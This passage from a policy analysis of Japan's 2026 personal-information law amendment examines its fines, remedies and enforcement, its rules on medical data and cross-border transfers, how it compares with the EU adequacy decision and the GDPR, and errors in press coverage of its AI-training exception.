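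The Japan Federation of Bar Associations responded to the study group in an opinion of 16 July 2026, the day before the government promulgated the amendment. It wanted the Diet to pass two other laws first, one on patients' rights and one on medical privacy. When the Diet passed the original APPI in 2003, committees of both houses asked the government to promptly consider a separate medical law, but Japan still has none.

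The bar federation would not require consent for every use. It accepted that a medical privacy law should weigh patients' interests against the need for data, considering how well the records are de-identified, whether someone has reviewed the project and whether patients can opt out. But it thought patients should always have some say, both when a system collects their records and when someone uses them. It wanted each patient to be notified individually, not just through a website. It also wanted someone other than the treating hospital to handle refusals, because patients may find it hard to say no to the people treating them.

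Both the study group and the bar federation look to the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health records that is due to apply in full in 2029. It allows records to be used for statistics and for training medical AI. The bar federation stresses that the system also lets patients opt out, requires an official body to approve each use, and forbids using the data for marketing, credit scoring or setting insurance terms. In the federation's view, Japanese supporters of the European model have paid too much attention to how it makes data available and too little to patients' rights.

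The bar federation and the medical association both see a practical danger in keeping everyone's records in a single large store. In the European system, the official body fetches records from hospitals only after it has approved a project. Japan has so far been building databases to which hospitals send records in advance. The bar federation prefers the European method and opposes using the national identification number to link patients' records.

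### Revising the medical guidelines

Hospitals may need an answer before there is any new law, because the exception could take effect at any time up to July 2028. In October, the commission's secretariat had not yet taken up the medical guidelines that the upper-house committee requested.

The three ministries have separately begun to revise the ethics guidelines. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that a task force first met on 30 October 2026. Its priorities include the distinction between new and existing samples and information, and the meaning of "intervention" in research. Changing that distinction could affect the pancreatic cancer project, because the hospital made the scans for treatment and the guidelines set different consent procedures for existing records. It would not settle whether the hospital's doctors could hand over those scans without breaking their duty of secrecy.

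## Whether the fines and remedies are strong enough

Projects under the statistics exception need no prior approval, so the law relies on punishing companies that misuse the data. Watanabe describes the amendment's basic idea as opening the entrance and strengthening the exit. The main addition to enforcement is an administrative fine that takes away the money a company received for breaking the law. The fine should hurt a company that sells data, but it does not cover one that leaks data through carelessness. In either case, consumer organisations will still be unable to sue on victims' behalf under the APPI.

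### How the fine works

Until now, companies faced criminal penalties only if they kept breaking the law after the commission ordered them to stop, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*. A data seller could therefore stop when the commission intervened and keep everything it had earned.

The new Article 148-3 lets the commission order a fine if a case meets five conditions, which PwC (2026) lists:

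1. The company committed one of the violations named in the article.
2. It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for ending it.
3. It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
4. The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
5. The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

The article names only four kinds of violation. In Watanabe's summary, they are:

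- supplying personal information to someone likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination, and similar improper uses
- obtaining personal information by deceit or other dishonest means, and using it
- giving personal data to a third party without the consent that Article 27(1) requires
- breaking the rules of the statistics exception, for instance by selling the data as they are or using them for something else

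Misusing contact details, such as email addresses that don't identify anyone, is not on the list.

The words "or for ending it" in the second condition cover a kind of extortion. For example, a website might publish the names and addresses of 5,000 bankrupt people and charge ¥10,000 to remove an entry. If 1,500 of them paid, the site would receive ¥15 million for stopping its own violation, and the commission could take that money.

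The fine is based on the value of what the company received, not on its turnover. The commission will increase the fine if it has fined the company before, and reduce it if the company reports its own violation. If a company starts an unlawful scheme before the provisions take effect and continues it afterwards, Watanabe and colleagues expect only the later part to count towards the fine.

### Four cases

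The table applies these conditions to four invented cases. The first and third assume that the company took too little care, that the harm was significant and that the commission had never fined it before.

| Case | Fine | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company earns ¥20 million by unlawfully selling 5,000 people's data | ¥20 million | It was paid for a violation on the list |
| A company earns ¥20 million by unlawfully selling 900 people's data | None | The sale affects too few people |
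| A developer receives 50,000 people's data under the exception, then earns ¥30 million by using them for another firm's advertising | ¥30 million | It broke the exception's ban on other uses |
| A company leaks a million people's records through poor security | None | Poor security is not on the list |

#### Selling 5,000 people's data

The fine comes to ¥4,000 per person. Since it is based on the money received, the company probably can't deduct the cost of compiling the list.

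The discount for companies that come forward could let a seller profit from breaking the law. If the discount were half, a seller that reported itself would pay ¥10 million and keep the other ¥10 million. That may be worth accepting, because the commission would otherwise never hear of some sales.

#### Selling 900 people's data

The second seller earned more per person, about ¥22,000, and keeps all the money unless the victims sue. The threshold is based on how many people a violation affects, not how badly it affects them. Selling a list of 900 psychiatric patients could do far more damage than selling a list of 5,000 people who bought garden furniture.

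The threshold also gives sellers a reason to divide their lists. The commission will need to explain in its guidelines whether it adds up several small sales by the same company. If it counts each sale separately, a broker could sell 5,000 names in six batches and avoid a fine.

#### Using data from the exception for advertising

The developer in the third case can be fined because another firm paid it to run the advertising. The outcome is less clear if the developer advertised its own products and sold ¥30 million more of them. Its customers would have paid for the products, not for the misuse of data, so on a strict reading of the second condition, the developer received nothing for the violation and would not be fined.

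Watanabe describes this violation more broadly, as profiting from using the data for another purpose, which might include the extra sales. Even then, the commission would have to estimate how many of those sales resulted from the data, and Watanabe expects gains to be hard to calculate in general. Guidelines on this point would be important because a company that receives data under the exception may be more tempted to use them in its own business than to sell them.

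Companies that supplied the data, such as supermarkets, could also be liable. An upper-house member asked about a supplier that had believed a developer's promise to use the data only for permitted AI work, when the developer was actually profiling individuals. The government answered that a supplier that took reasonable care would probably escape a fine, but that just believing the developer would not be enough. A supermarket that had charged ¥10 million for its records might have to hand over that amount. Watanabe advises suppliers to get the developer's plans in writing, record how they checked them, reserve the right to audit, and periodically compare the developer's work with its public notice.

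#### Leaking a million records

The fourth case would not lead to a fine, both because the violation isn't on the list and because the company earned nothing from it. To fine such a company, the Diet would need to add poor security to the list and also base the amount on something else, such as a share of turnover.

A developer may also avoid a fine when its model reveals personal details. The government told the Diet that developers who take the necessary technical precautions will not automatically break the exception's rules, or face a fine, if someone can still link the result to a person through a rare combination of details. This is reasonable, since no developer can promise perfect results. But it means the fine will mainly deter deliberate misuse and will do less to make developers improve their safeguards.

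### Whether losing the gain is enough

A fine equal to the gain from a violation leaves a company no worse off than if it had obeyed the law, so such a fine is a weak deterrent whenever the company might get away with it.

Suppose the company in the first case thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught. Its average loss would be a quarter of ¥20 million, or ¥5 million, leaving an average profit of ¥15 million. To remove that profit, the fine would have to be ¥80 million, which is the gain divided by the chance of being caught. The increase for repeat offenders helps only after the commission has caught the company once.

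Companies also risk losing customers and business partners, and they may have to pay lawyers. A supermarket chain would probably lose much more from the publicity than from paying back ¥20 million, but a data broker that few people have heard of has little reputation to protect. The formula is therefore weakest against the deliberately dishonest companies that the government says it targets.

In its tax request for the 2027 fiscal year, the commission asked that companies not be allowed to deduct the fines from their taxable income. At a tax rate of 30%, a deductible fine of ¥20 million would cost a company only ¥14 million, so the company would keep part of its gain. Fines under other Japanese laws are already non-deductible.

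European regulators have much broader powers to fine companies. Article 83 of the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious violations. The usual limit for poor security is half that, €10 million or 2%. A fine doesn't require a minimum number of victims or any profit from the violation.

For a company with a turnover of ¥1 trillion, the maximum fine under the European rules would be ¥40 billion in each of the first three cases and at least ¥20 billion in the fourth. In Japan, it would owe ¥20 million in the first case, one two-thousandth of the European maximum.

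That comparison exaggerates the practical difference. The European figures are ceilings, and regulators have to keep fines proportionate, so the fine for selling 5,000 people's data would normally be far less than ¥40 billion. Japan has no ceiling, and a company that earned ¥10 billion by selling data unlawfully would owe ¥10 billion. But a European regulator can set a fine well above the company's gain when it thinks that is needed as a deterrent, which the Japanese commission can't do for a first violation.

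### How business opposition narrowed the fine

Business groups opposed fines from 2024 on, mainly because they feared fines would discourage lawful uses of data. A company unsure whether a project is legal might abandon it rather than risk a penalty and bad publicity. JEITA had argued that conscientious companies are the most cautious. If so, fines would have the most effect on companies already trying to follow the law.

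According to a summary by Watanabe's law firm, 三宅法律事務所 (2025), the expert group that studied fines in 2024 suggested limiting them in four ways: to certain violations, to companies that were at fault in some way, to cases where people's rights had suffered, and to large-scale violations. The group also called on the commission to explain and apply the fines carefully, so that they did not hinder proper uses of data. The act now includes all four limits. It lists the violations that can lead to a fine and sets conditions on care, harm and the number of people affected.

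The range of violations shrank as well.

| Violation | Expert group's report, December 2024 | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Giving data to a third party without consent | Included | Included |
| Obtaining data dishonestly and using them | Included | Included |
| Improper use | Included | Mainly supplying people likely to break the law or discriminate |
| Using data beyond the stated purpose | Included | Left out, except under the statistics exception |
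| Poor security that leads to a leak affecting more than 1,000 people | Included | Left out |
| Breaking the rules of the statistics exception | The exception did not yet exist | Included |

The report presented these as options for discussion, and the commission's firm proposal in January 2026 no longer included poor security.

Because the fines leave out use beyond the stated purpose, whether a company can be fined for the same misuse depends on how it got the data. A supermarket that promised to use loyalty-card records only for discounts, and then used them for another firm's advertising, would break Article 18 but could not be fined for that. A developer that received the same records under the exception and used them for the same advertising could be fined. This makes sense if developers accept the risk of a fine in exchange for getting data without consent, but it makes less sense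 to the customer, who suffers the same misuse either way.

The business argument against fines is much weaker for the final version than it was for the 2024 options. To be fined, a company has to do something on a short list, be paid for it, take too little care, cause significant harm and affect more than 1,000 people. Few honest companies will meet all five conditions. The most likely to meet them by accident is a company that sells access to data while wrongly believing that the buyer is only its contractor, or that the buyer's project counts as making statistics. Clear guidelines would help such a company.

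### Poor security

Consumer groups, by contrast, thought the fines were too narrow. In a joint opinion in April 2026, the National Liaison Committee of Consumer Organizations and eight other groups said that leaving security failures out of the fines greatly weakened deterrence against large leaks. They called the bill a major retreat from the expert group's report and objected that the government had confined fines to "malicious" businesses. Their opinion is summarised by 消費者委員会 (2026), the government's advisory body on consumer affairs.

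The groups were right that the expert group had considered fines for poor security. But the expert group had left open whether Japan should introduce collective suits, so the groups overstated its position when they said the report treated such suits as indispensable.

There are good reasons to treat a leak differently from a sale. The company may itself be the victim of a crime, and a leak brings it no payment to hand over. It is also hard to judge how much security is enough, since attackers change their methods and a small clinic can't protect itself the way a bank does. A company that fears a large fine might also look less hard for leaks, because it would have to report any it found.

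But most of these are arguments for a careful rule, not for leaving leaks out completely. A company can gain by spending less on security than it should. The "reasonable care" condition already lets the commission excuse a company that did its best and was hacked anyway. The option in the 2024 report also covered only large leaks caused by a breach of the security duty, so it would have excluded the small incidents that make up most breach reports.

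If a developer neglects its security and leaks personal records, the commission can order improvements but can't fine it for the leak. This omission matters more because the exception lets developers pool the records of people who never chose to give them their data.

The government told the Diet that it had to make a "small start" because this was the first time the APPI had included such fines. It promised to examine the amounts and conditions in the three-yearly review. Starting small has some merit, because the commission has never calculated such a fine and could lose in court if it tried something too ambitious. But it also delays any changes, since the first review may not come until about 2031. The review may also have little evidence, because a narrow fine will produce few cases to show whether a broader one would work.

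### Collective suits

Collective suits to recover people's losses would have filled part of the gap left by the fine. They matter most where many people each lose a little. Suppose a million people's records leaked and a court would award each person ¥3,000. Hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to recover that amount, so the company might pay almost nothing. Together, the claims would be worth ¥3 billion, enough to give a company reason to reconsider its security budget. The money would also go to the victims, whereas the administrative fine goes to the state.

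Lawsuits to stop a company from violating the law would let someone besides the commission act, which is helpful if the commission is too busy or interprets the law differently. The nine consumer groups said that leaving these suits out would neglect the weakest part of the present system.

Business groups opposed both kinds, and they had some grounds for concern. A company could face a suit even after satisfying the commission, and a consumer organisation might interpret an unclear rule more strictly than the commission does. A suit over a million records could also cost much more than any fine based on gains, even if nobody had misused the data.

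The commission said it dropped the suits because the parties lacked cooperative relations and the place of consumer litigation in the APPI was unclear. The first problem is hard to fix, because companies that don't want to be sued have little incentive to build those relations. The second reason is stronger, because the people whose data an organisation handles are not always consumers. They may be its employees or patients, or strangers whose posts it has scraped, and a consumer group may not be the best one to sue for them.

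Those difficulties could justify a narrower scheme, such as one limited to customers and large leaks. Until the law changes, people can complain to the commission or sue individually.

### Orders and criminal penalties

The amendment also gives the commission stronger powers that don't depend on a company's gains. Besides ordering a company to stop a violation, the commission will be able to order it to tell the people affected, publish what happened, or take other steps to protect them. Watanabe expects such orders to specify whom the company must tell, what it must say and when. In the second case, the 900 people might learn that someone had bought their data, although the seller would not pay a fine.

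The commission will also be able to issue an emergency order when harm is imminent, without waiting for the harm to occur or first making a recommendation, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide. Such an order could matter more than a fine when a patient list has just appeared for sale, because a fine months later would not get the list back.

The commission can also ask companies that facilitate a violation, such as website hosts, platforms and cloud storage providers, to help stop it. They don't have to comply, but a large hosting company may prefer dropping a troublesome customer to publicly refusing a regulator.

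Criminal penalties will also rise. Chambers reports that the maximum prison sentence for unlawfully supplying a database will go from two years to three, and for other data offences from one year to two. The law currently punishes people who supply or steal data for dishonest gain, and the amendment adds those who do it to harm someone. An employee who posts a former partner's records out of spite could then go to prison even if they didn't profit from it.

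The amendment also makes it a separate offence to obtain personal information by deception, violence, threats or interference with its holder's controls, for dishonest gain or to cause harm. Police could therefore act against someone who tricks a hospital into handing over records, even before that person sells or uses them. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of ¥1 million, according to Watanabe's account of the promulgated law.

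These offences do not depend on the number of victims, so they partly make up for the 1,000-person threshold. They do little about poor security, because they require a dishonest aim, which a careless company lacks. Prison is a more serious threat than the criminal fines, because someone who expects to earn ¥20 million from a list will not worry much about losing ¥1 million.

### Whether the commission can enforce the rules

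The fine's effectiveness will depend on how well the commission investigates. To impose a fine, officials have to trace payments, count the people affected, assess the harm and examine what the company did to prevent the violation. A company with good lawyers can contest each point.

Finding the violation may be even harder. A customer whose details are leaked may receive a notice or find a fraudulent charge. But if a developer uses pooled records to improve its own advertising, customers may only see more accurate advertisements, without knowing why. The commission can use public notices to decide which projects to watch, but a dishonest developer's notice will look like any other. To catch the violation, officials would have to inspect the developer's systems or hear from an employee.

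The commission is already busy, and the amendment adds to its work. Both Diet committees asked for more staff and money for the commission, but neither specified how much. More investigators might deter companies as effectively as larger fines. In the first case, doubling the chance of being caught from 25% to 50% would cut the average profit from ¥15 million to ¥10 million, the same as doubling the fine.

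Fines are also hard to collect from companies without assets in Japan. The APPI applies to many of them, and the commission can order them to pay, but a government can normally seize property only in its own territory, and foreign courts are generally reluctant to collect another state's administrative penalties. Japan could collect from a foreign developer that has a Tokyo office or is owed money by Japanese customers, but one that scrapes Japanese websites from abroad and has no business in Japan could probably avoid paying.

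The commission would then have to rely on indirect pressure. It could publicise the violation, or ask a hosting company or the regulator in the developer's country for help. If a Japanese company had supplied the data, the commission could also investigate whether that company took reasonable care in choosing the developer. None of this would recover the money, but a foreign developer that wants more Japanese data may pay to keep its partners.

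## Foreign companies, European regulators and reaction abroad

Foreign companies can use the statistics exception on the same terms as Japanese ones if they have a system for complying with Japanese law. Some legislators feared that Japanese records would end up with foreign spies or enrich foreign technology companies. The amendment also raises the question of whether Japan still protects Europeans' data well enough to satisfy the EU.

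### Fears of a "digital colony"

Sanseito voted against both bills, citing digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own data and the technology built on that data. According to Watanabe, members of Sanseito and the Democratic Party for the People were among those who asked about companies linked to foreign intelligence services and the danger of Japan becoming a "digital colony", and whether agents of foreign governments should have to register.

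Foreign espionage and commercial exploitation are separate worries. A foreign intelligence service would want records it could trace to particular people, such as an official's psychiatric history. A foreign company could profit from Japanese data without identifying anyone, by training a model on hospital scans and selling the model to the same hospitals.

The government replied that the exception does not loosen the rules on sending data abroad. It said it would rely on security duties and cooperation with foreign authorities, and would withhold state-held data from companies when supplying it would harm the public interest. It had no current plan for reciprocity restrictions, which would deny Japanese data to companies from countries that refuse to share their own.

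### What the transfer rules require

According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), a company that relies on consent to send data abroad under Japanese rules must first tell people which country the data will go to, how that country protects personal data, and how the recipient will protect the data.

A company without consent has two main routes. It can send the data to a country that Japan's commission recognises as giving equivalent protection, as it has recognised the EU. Otherwise the recipient must commit itself to equivalent protection, usually in a contract, and the Japanese company must then:

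- check periodically that the recipient is keeping its promises, for example through annual written reports
- find out whether any foreign law might prevent the recipient from keeping them
- act if the recipient breaks the agreement, and stop sending data if the protection can't be maintained
- give people information about these arrangements when they ask, unless this would seriously disrupt its business

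The commission's guidelines give two examples of worrying foreign laws. One makes companies cooperate extensively with official demands for data. The other makes them store data locally, which could stop them from deleting someone's records on request.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to share loyalty-card records with a developer in a country whose intelligence service can demand any company's files. The chain would have to learn about that law and judge whether the developer could protect the records despite it. Few supermarkets know much about foreign intelligence law, and a developer under a secret order might not be allowed to tell them. The commission is still deciding what system a foreign recipient will need under the exception, so it could give data suppliers more help.

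The government's answer also leaves some cases uncovered. A developer abroad that copies Japanese posts directly from public websites has no Japanese supplier to check on it. If a finished model contains no personal data, the transfer rules don't stop its owner from taking it anywhere. The rules therefore offer some protection against spying, but they were never meant to keep the profits from Japanese data in Japan.

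### The October 2026 notification plan

The government has since been working on national security rules that would apply to some of the same data. On 5 October 2026 the Thai news agency InfoQuest, citing Japan's Kyodo News, reported a plan to amend the economic security law. Under the plan, organisations holding very large amounts of sensitive personal data would have to notify the government before passing the data to anyone else.

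The plan covers medical histories, locations, fingerprints and facial data, genetic information and financial transactions. This list differs from the APPI's sensitive personal information, which includes criminal records and creed but not bank transfers. The duty would depend on how much data an organisation holds, and Kyodo's sources expected it to apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals. It would also apply when they store data with an outside cloud service or data centre.

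The government was considering adding a step in which officials would decide whether to allow a transfer, mainly on national security grounds. This would be hard to reconcile with what it told the Diet about the exception, when it rejected advance examination because it wanted to encourage the use of data. A large hospital might meet every condition of the exception and still have to wait for officials to approve a project. But the officials would be judging whether the transfer endangered the country, not whether patients would object to it.

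The idea predates the privacy bill. In December 2025 the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) asked whether Japan needed to protect data centres and cloud services from foreign interference. In January 2026 the government's expert panel on economic security law outlined measures to protect important data held by private organisations.

In early October the notification duty was still only a plan. An expert panel was due to start discussing it later that month, along with penalties for organisations that evade it, and the government aimed to submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary Diet session. If the Diet passes the bill quickly, the duty could start at about the same time as the exception.

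On 26 October the government presented an expert panel with proposals to make people and organisations acting for foreign governments disclose their activities, according to News On Japan's *Japan Plans New Laws to Strengthen Intelligence Capabilities*. A register might help a hospital find out whether a developer is acting for a foreign government, provided the developer had registered honestly.

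### The EU's adequacy decision

On 23 January 2019 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decided that Japan protects personal data adequately, so a company in the EU can send personal data to a business in Japan much as it would to one in another EU country. Japan recognised the EU's protection in return.

The adequacy decision covers the APPI and a set of Supplementary Rules that give extra protection to data from the EU. These rules bind Japanese companies, and both the commission and individual Europeans can enforce them.

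The Japan Lawyers Association for Freedom warned that the amendment could lead the EU to withdraw this decision. Under the exception, for example, if a French hotel group sent guests' records to its Japanese subsidiary, the subsidiary could share them with an AI developer without asking the guests. If the EU withdrew the decision, European companies could still send data to Japan, but they would need other safeguards, such as special contracts.

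#### How the EU reviews Japan

The European Commission can amend, suspend or repeal an adequacy decision. Under the 2019 decision, it should move to suspend or repeal if there are signs that companies are breaking the Supplementary Rules or that Japan is not enforcing them effectively. It should also consider acting if Japanese authorities don't give it the information it needs. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, can ask the Commission to withdraw a decision that exceeds its powers.

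In each review, European officials meet Japan's commission. Representatives of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, may attend. The officials should also seek explanations of relevant information from civil society groups and the press, so the lawyers could raise their objections with the European officials.

The European Commission completed its only review of Japan so far in April 2023. Its *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision for Japan* (2023) found that Japan still gave adequate protection and proposed reviewing it every four years instead of every two, which would put the next review in about 2027. Since the exception may not start until July 2028, the reviewers may have to judge it before anyone has used it.

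#### The 2023 precedent

The first review dealt with a similar problem. In 2020 Japan had loosened its rules on pseudonymised data, mainly so that companies could use the data for statistical analysis. After talks with the European Commission, Japan's commission added a Supplementary Rule in March 2023. Under that rule, companies may use pseudonymised data from the EU only to produce aggregate results, and they may not use those results to support decisions about particular people.

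The European Commission concluded that these data had protection essentially equivalent to what the GDPR requires for statistics, so it does not object in principle to statistical work without consent. But it also relied on rules that required companies to remove identifying details and generally barred them from sharing the data with third parties. The new exception has no general duty to remove names, and one of its main purposes is to allow data sharing. The Commission also promised to watch closely how Japan applied the 2020 rules, so it is unlikely to overlook a broader exception.

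The 2023 episode suggests a less drastic outcome than withdrawal. The two sides could agree on another Supplementary Rule that requires pseudonymisation for data from the EU or excludes it from the exception. The French hotel group's European guests would then be better protected than its Japanese guests. That gap might later close, because Japan has already extended some of the extra protections for EU data to everyone.

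Other parts of the amendment may help Japan's case. The 2023 reviewers noted that the commission had relied more on guidance than on binding orders and encouraged it to carry out random checks. The amendment lets the commission impose fines for the first time, but it will still have to show that it uses this power.

#### What EU bodies have said

The European Commission has shown little sign of preparing to withdraw its adequacy decision for Japan. Its *Adequacy decisions* page lists documents up to 23 July 2026, but none about Japan since the 2023 review. On 23 July, thirteen days after the Diet passed the amendment, the Commission confirmed that South Korea still gave adequate protection.

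Japan and the EU had been trying to widen their arrangement before the bill. According to the Japanese commission's 2026 review of its international work, its chair and the European commissioner Michael McGrath announced in September 2025 that talks on academic research had ended successfully. They agreed to step up talks on data held by public bodies, and officials discussed progress that December. Japan's commission had published its proposal for the exception six months before the announcement, so European officials could have known about it. But they had not yet seen the bill, and their willingness to talk doesn't amount to approval.

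In its resolution, the lower-house committee asked the government to keep the detailed rules consistent with the GDPR and other foreign laws, while taking care not to discourage AI research and business too much.

The lawyers' warning is therefore right about the EU's powers, but withdrawal looks unlikely in the near future. The risk would grow if Japan's commission wrote weak rules and then refused to add safeguards for data from the EU.

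### AI training under EU law

Some reports contrasted Japan with Europe and wrongly described consent as a requirement for training AI there. The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, but consent is only one of them. Developers can also rely on "legitimate interests" if they need the data for a lawful purpose and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh the developers' interests.

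The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that this ground could cover AI training. It also said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must look at each case. The expert witnesses told the Diet much the same. In Japan, a developer that finds personal details in its finished model may never have qualified for the exception, but in the EU it could keep the model if it had a legal ground and followed the GDPR's other rules.

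| Subject | Japan's statistics exception | The GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | No consent for statistics and qualifying AI | No consent if another legal ground applies |
| Public sensitive information | Covered whoever published it | Covered if the person clearly made it public, or under another specific exception |
| Unpublished medical records | Companies may share them if they meet the conditions | Explicit consent, or a specific exception such as research or statistics based on law |
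| Removing identifying details for statistics | No general duty; companies may share only data the work requires | Required if the work can be done without identifying people |
| Right to refuse | No general right | A right to object, which a developer can sometimes override |
| Models about individuals | Outside the exception | Possible with a legal ground |

The amendment differs most from the GDPR on sensitive data. A developer in Japan will be able to collect a public post someone wrote about a friend's depression, while a developer in the EU would have trouble finding an exception that covers it. The GDPR is more flexible about the resulting model, since it can allow one that makes predictions about individual customers and Japan's exception does not.

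#### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission itself proposed loosening the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would expressly recognise AI development as a possible legitimate interest. It would also let developers keep small amounts of sensitive data accidentally left in their training material, if they had tried to avoid collecting such data and removed what they found when they reasonably could.

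The package would also change the definition of personal data. Sugimoto (2026) explains in *電子プライバシー規制に関するEUデジタル・オムニバス法案の概要と今後の見通し* that pseudonymised data could be personal for one company but not for another. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and kept the key, the coded records might not count as personal data for a developer that had no realistic way to identify the patients.

These changes need the approval of the European Parliament and the Council. The Council was still considering them on 12 June 2026, when more than 20 civil society groups urged it to rethink them, according to *Council of the EU Must Prevent GDPR Changes From Eroding Privacy Rights* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group. EPIC said the package went far beyond simplifying the law. The table above describes the GDPR without these changes.

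European regulators are also writing more detailed guidance. Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (September 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board had issued drafts on anonymisation and web scraping, which Japan's commission also has to decide on.

If the EU adopts the Omnibus, its law will move somewhat closer to Japan's, and the adequacy decision will probably be safer. The proposal on sensitive data would still be much narrower than Japan's exception. It covers data that developers collect by accident, while Japan's exception would also allow a hospital to hand over medical histories deliberately.

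### Headlines and errors

The first wave of foreign coverage came in April, after the cabinet had approved the bill but before the Diet began questioning ministers about it. Several websites treated the bill as already law.

In *Japan Amends APPI to Allow AI Training on Sensitive Data Without Consent*, Tech Jacks Solutions dated the enactment to 14 April, almost three months too early, and advised companies to plan for October 2026, although the exception may not start until July 2028. In another brief, it correctly explained that the Diet still had to vote, and in a third it dated the government's approval to 12 April, five days late.

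That brief cites The Register, a British technology news site, for the statement that the exemption covers health and biometric data, but not for the wrong date. The statement is correct about medical histories but incomplete about biometric data, because the amendment also gives people new rights over measurements of their faces.

Tech Jacks also wrote that the exemption covers "statistical research" and not commercial uses in general. That description could mislead companies, because the exemption depends on whether the result describes individuals, and a commercial use such as a supermarket's sales forecast can qualify.

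#### Presumed consent

apd.cat's *Japan will allow using personal data without consent for AI* (2026) made a more serious mistake. It described the reform as a general model of presumed consent, in which people are assumed to have given permission. Under the amendment, a company that wants to sell customer records to an advertiser still needs the customers' consent, and their silence does not count as agreement.

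The phrase makes the exception sound milder than it is in one respect. People can usually withdraw presumed consent by objecting, but the exception gives them no general right to refuse. apd.cat reported this correctly, and also reported Matsumoto as saying that a general opt-out would be an obstacle to adopting AI.

Sim's *Japan Relaxes Data Protection Rules to Accelerate AI Innovation* describes a shift away from a "consent-based model", which overstates how much the old law depended on consent. Companies could already collect ordinary personal information without consent, and they will still need consent for most sharing.

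#### Wire reports

The news agencies' short reports in July were more accurate but left out important conditions. Jiji Press wrote that the exemption covers "statistical analysis and AI development", which could suggest that any AI project qualifies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti*, a Turkish report based on Kyodo, described it almost identically. Neither report mentioned that companies must publish their projects.

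InfoQuest's report of 10 July erred in the other direction, giving Thai readers a more reassuring picture than the law justifies. It said companies could use sensitive information only in a form that did not identify anyone. The law requires that of the result, but not of the data used to produce it.

### Specialists and the "narrow lane"

Lawyers who analysed the bill described a more limited change. In *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the Tokyo lawyer Takashi Nakazaki called the new concept of statistical processing "not a free pass". In his account, the bill loosens some consent rules and tightens others without adopting a European system of legal grounds. Baker McKenzie similarly saw a more nuanced, risk-based approach.

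The exception is a "narrow lane" in what it lets companies do with the data, but less so in who may use it and what they may collect. Any business can apply it to almost any kind of personal data.

The lawyers were also writing mainly for companies that might use the exception, and those companies most need to know how easily a project could fall outside it. Patients have more reason to care that a hospital may share their records without asking them. They can learn that from a headline about AI without consent, but they won't learn about the limits that Nakazaki stressed.
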